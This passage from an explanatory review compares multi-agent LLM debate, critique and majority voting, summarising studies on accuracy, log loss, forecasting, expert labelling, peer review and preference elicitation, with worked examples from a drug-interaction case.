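This formula only works for answers that are right or wrong. For probabilities, the size of each change also matters. The average reduction in log loss is the share of cases that revision improves times the average improvement, minus the share it worsens times the average worsening.

Suppose a critic claims that the patient has stopped the interacting medicine, and the system lowers its risk estimate from 0.72 to 0.10. If the claim is true and the risk is 0.10, the expected log loss falls from 1.18 to 0.33. If the claim is false and the risk is 0.72, the expected log loss rises from 0.59 to 1.69. Because accepting a false claim raises the loss more than accepting a true one lowers it, this revision reduces the loss on average only if more than 56% of such claims are true.

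Scores also let an agent revise its estimate partially. If 70% of such claims are true and nobody can check this one, the pharmacy agent's best estimate is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.29. A line quoted from the notes would help much more than the unsupported claim, because the agent could then move all the way to 0.10.

### Should the critic have to disagree?

Telling a model to find errors makes it more likely to change wrong answers, but also right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Confidence v.s. Critique* by having Llama3-8B revise its own answers to three sets of questions. When the prompt only repeated the question, the model corrected 29% of its wrong answers and changed 9% of its right answers to wrong ones. When the prompt told it to find errors, those figures rose to 49% and 32%. The break-even accuracy, below which revision helps, fell from 76% to 60%, so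 the more critical prompt was useful for fewer teams.

A separate critic can cause the same problem. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had one agent plan how to clean a data table and another criticise the plan. The critic made 23.5 suggestions per task when told to challenge every claim, compared with 2.9 from a critic that checked facts. The planner, Claude 4 Sonnet, accepted 95% of the aggressive critic's suggestions, and about half of the steps it added addressed problems that didn't exist.

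They then let the critic run code on the table and told the planner to accept only objections that cited specific evidence from the data. The score below is the share of planned steps that refer to columns that exist.

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.814 |
| Planner checks its own work with code | 0.801 |
| Critic without code | 0.743 |
| Critic with code | 0.817 |
| Critic with code, and planner demands evidence | 0.867 |

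Parmar and colleagues conclude that a separate critic is essential, but their results better support requiring evidence than requiring a second agent. They didn't test whether a planner working alone would also improve if it had to cite evidence before making changes. A plan can also refer to real columns and still be bad.

They also propose a rule for when critique helps. It assumes that every mistaken objection to a right answer spoils that answer. If the proposer can fix every fault the critic finds, then under this rule critique helps only when the critic judges answers correctly more often than the proposer answers correctly. The rule fitted the direction of their results, but this is weaker evidence for it because they mostly labelled the critic's accuracy "high" or "low" instead of measuring it.

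### Who answers, who votes and who decides

Some critics also answer the question themselves. In *PEAR* (2026), each critic has its own answer and critiques another agent's answer, reasoning and confidence. The other agent then accepts or rejects each critique. A critic that has worked through the problem may notice steps that a casual reader would miss, but it may also treat any difference from its own answer as a fault. In the drug case, the heart agent shouldn't object to 0.80 merely because its own score is 0.10.

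A designer can prevent that by separating criticism from answering. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a critic that must not assume the answer is right or wrong. It can report only a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy, and it can't propose a new answer. The critic has no vote, so it affects the result only if the agent that revises the answer accepts its criticism. This protects the result from unsupported disagreement, but the proposer can ignore a good objection.

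In *WISE* (Cherian, Lohit and Peng, 2026), critics assess proposed solutions without solving the problem again. Each critic explains its assessment and rates the solution 0 for wrong, 1 for unsure or 2 for right. A statistical formula uses these ratings and estimates of each agent's reliability to choose the final answer. Between rounds, a coordinator that can't see the original problem turns the criticism into questions for the agents proposing solutions.

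A separate judge can decide when the proposer and critics still disagree. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) use this design in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* to check whether summaries match their source documents. They assign half the agents the initial position that the summary is accurate and the other half the position that it isn't, because models often find real errors once told that a summary contains some. The agents can change their positions in later rounds, and the debate stops if they all agree.

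If the agents don't agree, several judges read the final arguments in different random orders and take a majority vote, which reduces the effect of argument order on the result. A judge can still choose the wrong side, and agents can still persuade one another of a wrong answer. The system can therefore run several separate debates and vote on their results, so that a mistake in one debate doesn't spread to the others.

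## Does discussion beat a vote on questions with a known answer?

In most tests on questions with a known answer, a majority vote over independent answers is right about as often as debate and uses much less computation. Discussion has its clearest advantage on questions that need a short written explanation, because a vote can't combine the good parts of several explanations.

### Early doubts

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested three debate systems on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly with GPT-3.5. The debate systems didn't reliably beat self-consistency, in which a single model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen.

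The settings mattered a lot, though. In Multi-Persona, a system by Liang and colleagues, two agents take opposing sides before a judge. Smit and colleagues told the second agent how often to agree. At 90% agreement, Multi-Persona went from the worst system to the best on questions from the US medical licensing exam. On arithmetic questions designed to mislead, more disagreement worked better. They found the 90% setting using a subset of the same exam questions, which inflates the result. The setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral, an open-weight model.

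Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a better prompt could replace discussion. On questions about common sense, mathematics and logic, a single ChatGPT-3.5 agent averaged 67.4% and the best discussion format 71.7%. When the prompt included a worked example, the single agent averaged 75.6% and the best discussion format 74.5%. Discussion therefore seems to have made up for a weak prompt. Two of the three tests had only 100 questions each, so the single agent's one-point lead is weak evidence that it was better than discussion.

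Wang and colleagues also looked at cases where a single agent got the answer right but discussion got it wrong. Sometimes a judge picked the wrong side, but more often an agent dropped its correct answer after reading wrong ones.

### Separating the vote from the debate

A debate that ends in a vote collects several answers and also lets the agents respond to one another. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the two effects separately. Five copies of a model first answered alone, and a majority vote over those answers showed the effect of collecting them without discussion. In the debate condition, the agents then read one another's answers, revised their own and voted at the end. The prompt was a standard one that didn't ask for criticism.

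The seven benchmarks were:

- arithmetic with six numbers
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- professional medicine and formal logic, both from the MMLU exam
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text
- CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions
- HH-RLHF, which asks which of two responses people judged more helpful and harmless

The table gives the percentage of right answers for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Debate" means two rounds in which every agent sees every answer.

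| Benchmark | Qwen alone | Qwen vote | Qwen debate | Llama alone | Llama vote | Llama debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
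| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

The vote scores higher on average, but for Qwen its whole lead comes from arithmetic and GSM8K. Debate matched or beat the vote on each of the other five benchmarks, averaging 70.3% against 69.1%. Most of those gaps are tiny. In formal logic, for example, debate got only two more of the 126 questions right. For Llama, the vote also did better on medicine, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA.

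Votes probably do so well in arithmetic because wrong answers rarely match. If two agents get the sum right and three make different mistakes, the right answer still wins. Wrong answers match more often in multiple choice because there are only a few options. On HH-RLHF, a coin toss would score 50% and the models did barely better, so a vote could add little.

Choi and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and who reads whom. In the sparse layout, each agent sees only some of the others, and in the centralised one, a single agent merges everyone's answers in each round. These are the averages over all seven benchmarks:

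| Layout | Qwen: 2, 3 and 5 rounds | Llama: 2, 3 and 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 73.8, 71.1, 70.5 | 69.3, 67.9, 67.6 |
| Sparse | 73.3, 72.2, 71.6 | 69.9, 67.9, 67.5 |
| Centralised | 65.5, 66.1, 66.7 | 60.9, 60.5, 56.7 |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

No variant of debate reached the vote's average, and more rounds usually made the results worse. The comparison also favoured debate by giving it more tokens. If a reply again makes up half the tokens of an independent call, the opening answers and two rounds of debate use about as many tokens as 35 independent answers, whereas the vote used only five answers.

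The pattern held for larger models, with smaller gaps. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote got 94.3% on GSM8K and two-round debate got 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored within about one percentage point of each other on all four benchmarks. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate beat the vote on medicine by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

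Some earlier results in favour of debate may be due to how researchers extracted the answers. A program has to find the final answer in the agents' reasoning, and it can miss a correct one. With the extraction method from the original 2023 debate work, Choi and colleagues measured 75.3% for debate on GSM8K and 67.0% for the vote. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote did better, with 94.0% compared with 88.7% for debate.

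### Why debate might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They define an agent's belief as its probability of giving each possible answer, and represent that belief as a set of imaginary past votes. The following example has five identical agents and two possible answers.

1. Each agent starts with three imaginary votes for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Its belief in the right answer is 3/5, so it answers correctly 60% of the time.
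2. Without debate, the agents answer independently and take a vote. The majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 agents, it would be right 85% of the time.
3. In a debate, each agent adds the five answers it has seen, including its own, to its stock. If *k* of them are right, its new belief is (3 + *k*)/10.
4. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the new belief averages (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6, the same as before.

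The gain in step 2 is the effect Condorcet described in his jury theorem. With more than two possible answers, a large enough group will almost always choose the right one if it is the most likely answer, even if it lacks a majority of the agents' belief. The guarantee is weak for small teams, because the theorem applies only above *K*/Δ² agents, where *K* is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead over the next. With four answers and a lead of 0.2, that is more than 100 agents.

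Step 4 makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. If *p*ₜ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*, then

E[*p*ₜ | beliefs after round *t* − 1] = *p*ₜ₋₁.

A particular debate can still go well or badly. If all five agents happen to be right, everyone's belief rises to 0.8, and if all are wrong, it falls to 0.3. These changes cancel out on average, so critique corrects as many answers as it spoils.

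The proof assumes that each agent has the same average belief as the agents it hears from. This is true of identical agents that all see one another, but it can fail when they are connected in a line or a ring. A weak agent can also learn from stronger ones, but if all the agents see one another and start with equally large stocks of votes, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale.

The theorem rules out any gain from debate by assuming that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. A right answer with a clear proof adds one vote, and so does a wrong answer with a muddled argument. If good arguments persuaded agents more often than bad ones, belief in the right answer would rise. The theorem therefore can't settle whether debate works, because that depends on whether the models can tell good arguments from bad.

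The theorem applies to each agent's belief, not to the final vote, which can get worse. In the example, the majority is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% after one round. After that round, all the agents have updated on the same five answers, so an unlucky opening round misleads them all.

### Does the model fit real agents?

As a check, Choi and colleagues plotted the agents' average accuracy over five rounds of debate and reported that it barely changed. Their figures support this on most benchmarks, but on formal logic the Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth.

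The arithmetic results are a bigger problem for the theory. Qwen got 81.4% right alone, but the debating agents averaged only 54.0% in round 1 and then stayed near 49%. A martingale would not drop 27 points in one step, so something about the debate prompt probably made the agents less accurate. They may have edited the answers they were shown instead of redoing the sum.

The theory does suggest how to improve debate, which is to make right answers harder to lose than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

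- An agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate.
- An agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority of the previous round.
- An agent adopts the previous majority's answer with a probability of 30%, and otherwise answers again.

The first rule raised Qwen's average to 82.9% after five rounds. This rule is only a thought experiment, because applying it requires having the right answer in advance. Part of the gain is automatic, since agents with wrong answers try again each round and right answers can't be lost.

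The other two rules use the majority answer as a proxy for the correct one, which helps because the majority is right more often than a single agent. Each raised the accuracy of two-round debate to about 76.3%, still slightly below the original vote's 76.9%, so the rules mostly kept debate from making the vote's result worse.

### When a vote has little to count

In *Roundtable Policy*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit from discussion. They put questions from nine areas of science to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Many questions needed a short written explanation, such as why crystals start to form faster at lower temperatures but grow faster at higher ones. Language models graded the answers against a reference on a scale from −100 to 100.

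The gains below are relative to the average of the nine models working alone. In Mixture-of-Agents, models read earlier answers and write new ones, which another model then merges. In Roundtable Policy, which Yao and colleagues propose, a model merges the answers in a single step. That model also receives a record of each model's scores on earlier questions.

| Method | Tokens per task | Gain |
|---|---|---|
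| Majority vote | 4,830 | 5.0% |
| Debate | 14,510 | 11.0% |
| Debate with stated confidence | 14,620 | 11.4% |
| Debate with a judge | 15,020 | 11.1% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 15,310 | 13.4% |
| Roundtable Policy | 5,360 | 13.0% |

Yao and colleagues regard the debate variants, Mixture-of-Agents and their own method as comparable, because the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The vote did clearly worse, averaging 77.1 over the nine areas, compared with 80.0 for GPT-4o alone and 81.5 for plain debate.

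Much of this is probably because the answers were explanations. A vote has to choose an existing answer, and two good explanations rarely use the same words. Agents that read several explanations can take a correct point from each. The vote also gave the weakest models as much influence as GPT-4o.

Merging might be enough to get this benefit, since Roundtable Policy gained as much as debate using about a third of the tokens and without any exchange between the agents. The gains may also be overstated, because language-model graders can prefer fuller or more polished text, which merging tends to produce. Yao and colleagues repeated the grading with four other models, and both debate and Mixture-of-Agents still beat the vote each time, though the size of the gains varied.

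### Should a debate end in a vote or in agreement?

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of ending a discussion. Three copies of Llama 3 with different expert roles discussed each question in every condition, so the results don't compare discussion with voting alone. Under the voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted on their final answers, while under the consensus rules they stopped as soon as enough of them agreed with the current answer.

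With the 8-billion-parameter model, voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on three reasoning tests, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on three knowledge tests. The table shows these averages alongside those of the 70-billion-parameter model and of a single agent that reasons step by step. The voting rows leave out approval voting, in which agents can support several answers. It often failed to produce a winner because agents approved nearly everything.

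| | Knowledge, 8B | Reasoning, 8B | Knowledge, 70B | Reasoning, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 38.4 | 46.3 | 60.7 | 71.0 |
| Discussion, then vote | 37.5 | 56.7 | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Discussion until consensus | 40.3 | 43.5 | 58.4 | 65.6 |

Voting's 13.2-point advantage depends heavily on one test. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, the smaller model scored 54.8% with voting and 28.4% with consensus, but it often failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. The larger model didn't have this problem, and it scored slightly higher with consensus (60.9%) than with voting (59.6%). On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, each model scored almost the same with either method.

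With the larger model, the gap remained only on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test in which some questions have no answer in the text. In the breakdown for the smaller model, voting did better on the answerable questions and consensus on the unanswerable ones. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus helps because several agents have to check a claim before the group accepts it. That would fit the result on unanswerable questions, where the main danger is accepting an invented answer.

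Voting also took more rounds of discussion than consensus, averaging 3.38 against 1.42, so the experiment didn't completely isolate the effect of the decision rule. With the larger model, the single agent had the highest average on both kinds of test, so the choice between voting and consensus matters less.

Kaesberg and colleagues then varied the number of rounds before the vote from one to ten, using StrategyQA. Accuracy fell slightly as rounds were added, although it jumped at round ten. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly. Having the agents work more independently helped more, raising accuracy by 3.3 points when every agent wrote its own first answer and by 7.4 points with collective refinement.

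Kaesberg and colleagues found that letting agents challenge the group's final answer and write a replacement didn't improve results, and on the reasoning tests it made them worse in about 3% of cases. The agents did object to 75% of the wrong answers that the researchers swapped in from another model.

### Giving one agent the whole budget

Besides a vote, another alternative to debate is to let a single agent use the same amount of computing to think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared the two by fixing the number of tokens available for reasoning, which a team had to divide among its members. The questions required several linked facts, such as a person's employer and then the city where that employer was founded.

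They tested one agent against five kinds of team, using Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the debate design, two agents answered alone and criticised each other, and a third call produced the final answer. In the ensemble design, several agents answered independently and a judge chose the best answer. These are the average percentages of right answers over the four models and two sets of questions:

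| Reasoning tokens | Single agent | Debate | Ensemble with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the highest average at each of these budgets, but its lead was small once every agent had enough tokens to reason. At 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, although Tran and Kiela note that no system could reason usefully with so few. Debate was the most consistently strong team design. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it beat the ordinary single agent on the harder set of questions at every budget, including by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Prompting the single agent to analyse the question first raised its score to 45.5%, which closed most of that gap.

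Debate's lead over the ensemble is weak evidence about how debate compares with majority voting, because a judge picked the ensemble's answer. The token budgets were upper limits, and a single Gemini agent often used far less than its budget, while teams used more tokens because they made several calls.

Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument for using a single agent rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A message that an agent writes from its material can't contain more information about the answer than the material does. An agent that reads all the material can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only the messages, provided it uses everything it reads.

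Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in the material with random ones and compared a single Qwen3 agent with a team that worked through the question in steps. The single agent did better when 30% of the text was replaced, but the team did better at 70%. Dividing up the work may therefore help when the material is full of misleading text. Tran and Kiela didn't test debate under these conditions.

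These experiments use older models than the best now available, so the exact gaps may differ for newer models. When Tran and Kiela compared several Gemini versions without a token limit, newer versions improved both the single agent and the step-by-step team, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. Ferreira and colleagues compared 23 models and also found almost no difference between debate and a vote over the same number of answers.

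### Probabilities and separate evidence

Counting right answers can't show whether discussion improves the agents' probabilities, and discussion can make forecasts worse even when belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected value stays the same. In the example with five agents, belief in the right answer still averages 0.6 after a round of debate, but it ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. If the agents reported these beliefs as forecasts, their average log loss would rise from 0.511 to 0.529, because a fall in belief raises log loss more than an equal rise lowers it.

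The agents in these tests also worked from the same question and material. In the drug case, the heart agent's notes contain an entry about the stopped medicine. A vote can't use that entry, and neither can the agents in Choi and colleagues' model, because they receive only one another's verdicts.

Tran and Kiela's argument applies to the drug case only if one model can read all three files. If privacy rules or the length of the records keep the files apart, each agent can learn facts from the others' messages that it couldn't get by thinking for longer.

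## Does discussion beat an average on ratings, preferences and forecasts?

In some studies of ratings and forecasts, discussion slightly improved on a median or a majority vote. In others, it made the agents' judgements more alike without making them more accurate, or made the joint judgement worse.

An ideal experiment on the drug case would give the heart, kidney and pharmacy agents the same patients every time and combine their judgements in five ways: the minimum, the maximum, the average, fixed-order discussion and propose-and-critique discussion. Each study below covers only part of this comparison. In most of them, the agents also share their evidence, which removes the main reason for having the drug agents discuss a patient.

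### A vote, an average and a panel with the same two agents

*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. GPT-4o-mini judged 350 pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and correctly chose the better answer in 61.7% of them. Two agents, GPT-4o-mini itself and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then rated each verdict from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as accuracy and logic. The system kept only verdicts with a combined rating above 4.5.

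In two conditions, the agents rated the verdicts independently and a formula combined the ratings. In the panel condition, the second agent read the first agent's ratings and explanations before giving its own, and the two then voted. The table gives the percentage of kept verdicts that were right.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 79.1 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
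| Average | 75.0 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 85.7 | 75.6 |
| Panel, then vote | 71.6 | 68.6 | 80.4 | 75.0 | 72.6 |

All three methods did better than either agent alone, which reached about 70% at most.

With only two agents, a majority means both, so this vote is the same as the minimum rule. If the agents rate a verdict 4.9 and 4.3, the system keeps it under the average, which is 4.6, but discards it under the vote. Every verdict that passes the vote also passes the average, so the vote's higher percentage may come from keeping fewer verdicts. The measure doesn't count correct verdicts that the system discards, so it can't show which formula is better overall.

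The panel is easier to compare with the vote because both end with the same rule. The only difference is that the panel's second agent saw the first one's ratings, and the panel's share of correct verdicts was 4.7 percentage points lower. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents' opinions converged. That would be especially harmful here, because requiring both agents to approve only helps if the second sometimes rejects what the first approved.

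The gap is still weak evidence. Even if each method had kept 200 verdicts, each overall figure would have a standard error of about three points, and 85.7% in coding could be six verdicts out of seven. The panel also involved very little discussion, since the first agent never saw a response from the second. More elaborate versions did no better, though. Adding a third agent or distinct roles lowered the result slightly, and adding an agent to summarise the ratings lowered it to 65.4%.

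### Forecasts of real events

Forecasts are a better match for the drug agents' scores because they are probabilities and can be measured with log loss. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested discussion on 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. One was whether new US unemployment claims would exceed 220,000 in a particular week.

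In groups of three, agents first made independent forecasts and gave their reasons. Each agent then read the other two forecasts and reasons, reviewed the arguments critically, and either revised or kept its own forecast. Schneider and Schramm used the median as the group's forecast, calculating it before and after this single exchange. The agents didn't have to answer criticisms, so the exchange was less demanding than the propose-and-critique discussion of the drug.

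Some groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one model. Each question came with three pieces of background information, which a model had extracted from Metaculus comments. Either every agent received all three pieces, or each agent received one. In the table, *p* is the probability of a change at least as large as the one shown, in either direction, if discussion had no effect.

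| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models | One piece each | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | One piece each | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Different models that shared all the information improved by 0.020. The typical forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 60.6% before the exchange and 61.8% after it. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.020 improvement runs from about 0.004 to 0.036, so the true effect could be close to zero. A common correction for running four tests would require *p* < 0.0125, which this result would not meet.

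When different models each had one piece of information, the average improvement was about the same, but the changes varied much more between questions. In this condition, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.047, more than twice the observed effect.

The copies of one model got slightly worse, though chance could explain that. Nearly all of the rise with shared information came from Gemini, whose groups went from 0.651 to 0.703 (higher is worse). They would have scored 0.693 by answering 50% every time.

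The results for separate information are a weak test of whether agents can pool evidence, because the background information hardly mattered. Giving agents one piece or all three didn't reliably improve their independent forecasts. For the question about unemployment claims, one piece listed the states where claims had recently risen or fallen most. Passing this on contributes far less than a heart agent's report that the patient has stopped the interacting medicine. Schneider and Schramm accept that this limits what they can conclude about pooling.

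Discussion also used more computing than the method it was compared with. Two rounds among three agents can use as much computing as nine independent forecasts, but the study compared discussion with the median of only three forecasts. Extra computing alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the copies of one model also had a second round and didn't improve.

The choice of model seems to matter far more than discussion. With shared information, groups of Claude copies had a log loss of 0.437 before discussion, and groups of Gemini copies had 0.651. That gap is ten times the gain from discussion, though part of it may be luck because the Claude and Gemini groups answered different questions, about 67 each.

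### Labels and verdicts

Discussion did better in a test of expert labelling. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had teams of three different models label 1,000 texts from finance, law and biomedicine that human experts had already labelled. In one task, the models decided whether a sentence about monetary policy pointed towards easing, tightening or neither.

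Each model labelled a text alone and explained its choice. If all three agreed, the system accepted the label. Otherwise the models read one another's labels and reasons and labelled the text again, for up to two rounds. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. Accuracy rose with each round, and discussion beat a majority vote over the first labels for all three combinations of models.

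The vote may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the first labels came from a prompt that told the models to reason step by step. This instruction lowered the average accuracy of each of the four models that Tseng and colleagues tested with and without it, by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. A vote over direct answers might have narrowed the gap.

Tseng and colleagues also calculated how accurate each team would have been if it had settled on the right label whenever at least one model started with it. Discussion was always less accurate than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever changed its label, whether that label was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but gave up right labels as well as wrong ones. When all three models started with the same wrong label, there was no discussion.

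The results are more mixed when agents judge other models' answers. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares a majority vote with a debate in which agents read the earlier responses and revise their own until they agree or run out of rounds. In two of its tests, JudgeBench and LLMBar, a judge picks the better of two responses. Li and colleagues also took their pairs from JudgeBench. LLMBar tests whether judges notice that a response hasn't followed its instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

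| Model | JudgeBench, vote | JudgeBench, debate | LLMBar, vote | LLMBar, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.5 | 59.7 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 68.1 | 77.8 | 81.8 |

On LLMBar, debate helped every model, by 2.8 points on average. On JudgeBench, the average gain was only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. On a set of reasoning questions, debate lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.8 points and Qwen's by 4.4, while the other two models barely changed.

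Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that debate beats a vote over the first answers. This seems to contradict the martingale result of Choi and colleagues, which uses a model where agents only count answers. In the model of Hu and colleagues, an agent estimates how likely each response would be if a particular understanding of the question were correct, so the reasoning in a response can count as evidence.

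Their proof assumes that at least one of the first responses comes from the correct understanding, but under their updating rule that isn't always enough. Suppose one response is twice as likely under the correct understanding as under a wrong one, and two others are each twice as likely under the wrong one. Multiplying the three ratios gives 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, so together the responses favour the wrong understanding by two to one, even if the agents weigh them exactly as the theory says they should.

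### Reviews of research papers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) follows agents through a longer discussion. Up to eight models from different companies reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models wrote independent reviews, read the response to the reviews, discussed the paper and passed it to an area chair, the person who normally makes the decision. At each stage, the study compared the models with records of what human reviewers had done.

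Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as one human's scores agreed with another's. But a panel of eight models was only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. All eight together still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Models also share errors outside peer review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one public set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

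Discussion didn't fix the models' shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

This kind of convergence does not improve an average. If three reviewers rate a paper 3, 5 and 7, and discussion moves them to 4, 5 and 6, the average is still 5 and its error is unchanged, but the smaller spread makes the panel look more certain. A designer who calls in a human when reviewers disagree would then do so less often, even though the average is no more accurate.

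The researchers tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

In a separate test, nine models acted as area chairs. They unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI-written reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Part of that difference comes from the conference having based its decisions on those same human reviews.

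The whole study has a similar limitation, since it measures agreement with human reviewers, who can be wrong. Newsroom America points out that the main count of missed weaknesses also gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed. Some shared errors could therefore be cases where the models were right. Wei and colleagues consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns, but think a human should stay involved when a panel of models scores papers.

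### Preferences

Sometimes a designer wants the agents to disagree. In Boresta and colleagues' work on an outpatient clinic, an intake agent represents patients' access, a provider agent the doctor's workload and a scheduler agent efficient use of the clinic. Their ratings of waiting time, overtime and idle time become weights for choosing a schedule. Using three agents adds little if they end up with the same priorities regardless of their roles.

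All three agents ran on the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Boresta and colleagues checked whether each agent gave more weight to its own concern than the other two did, for example whether the intake agent cared most about waiting time. They checked this in four situations: a balanced clinic, one with long waits, one with a lot of overtime, and no description of the clinic. This gave 12 measures of role difference. The table shows how many were clearly positive, unclear or clearly reversed, based on 95% confidence intervals.

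| | Positive | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging kept all 12 by construction. In this experiment, a program moves each rating 35% of the way towards the group's mean in each of three rounds, which leaves it at about 27% of its original distance from the mean. Ratings of 8, 5 and 5 for waiting time become roughly 6.5, 5.7 and 5.7. The intake agent's rating is still the highest because this rule never changes the order of the ratings. A complete average would have left all three agents at 6 and erased every difference, so the 12 out of 12 result isn't in itself a reason to prefer averaging.

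Discussion weakened the agents' response to the state of the clinic. Before any exchange, agents told that patients were waiting 25 to 40 minutes longer raised their ratings for waiting time by 0.59 points on average. After three rounds of discussion, this increase shrank to 0.29 points when agents exchanged only scores and 0.19 when they also exchanged arguments. The response to more overtime fell from 2.51 points to 0.98 and 1.27, respectively. Averaging keeps these responses in full because it leaves the group's mean rating unchanged.

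A possible explanation is that the agents seem to have paid more attention to one another than to the clinic. In the second and third rounds with arguments, they cited something another agent had argued in 96% of valid messages. In the clinic with long waits, they cited the waiting time as a fact they had used in only 9% of valid messages.

The agents also did not reliably reach agreement. In the clinic with a lot of overtime, the weights they gave their priorities were about twice as far apart after discussion as before, whereas the paper reviewers had converged.

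It is hard to see why a weaker response would be better when the agents' instructions hadn't changed, though it could be in principle, because no correct set of weights exists for these invented clinics. The discussing agents also had to answer in whole numbers, while the averaging program could keep fractions, so rounding may have hidden some small differences between roles. The test used only one small model and ten clinic descriptions, so the result is a reason to check for this problem, which larger models may not have.

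### Decisions to escalate

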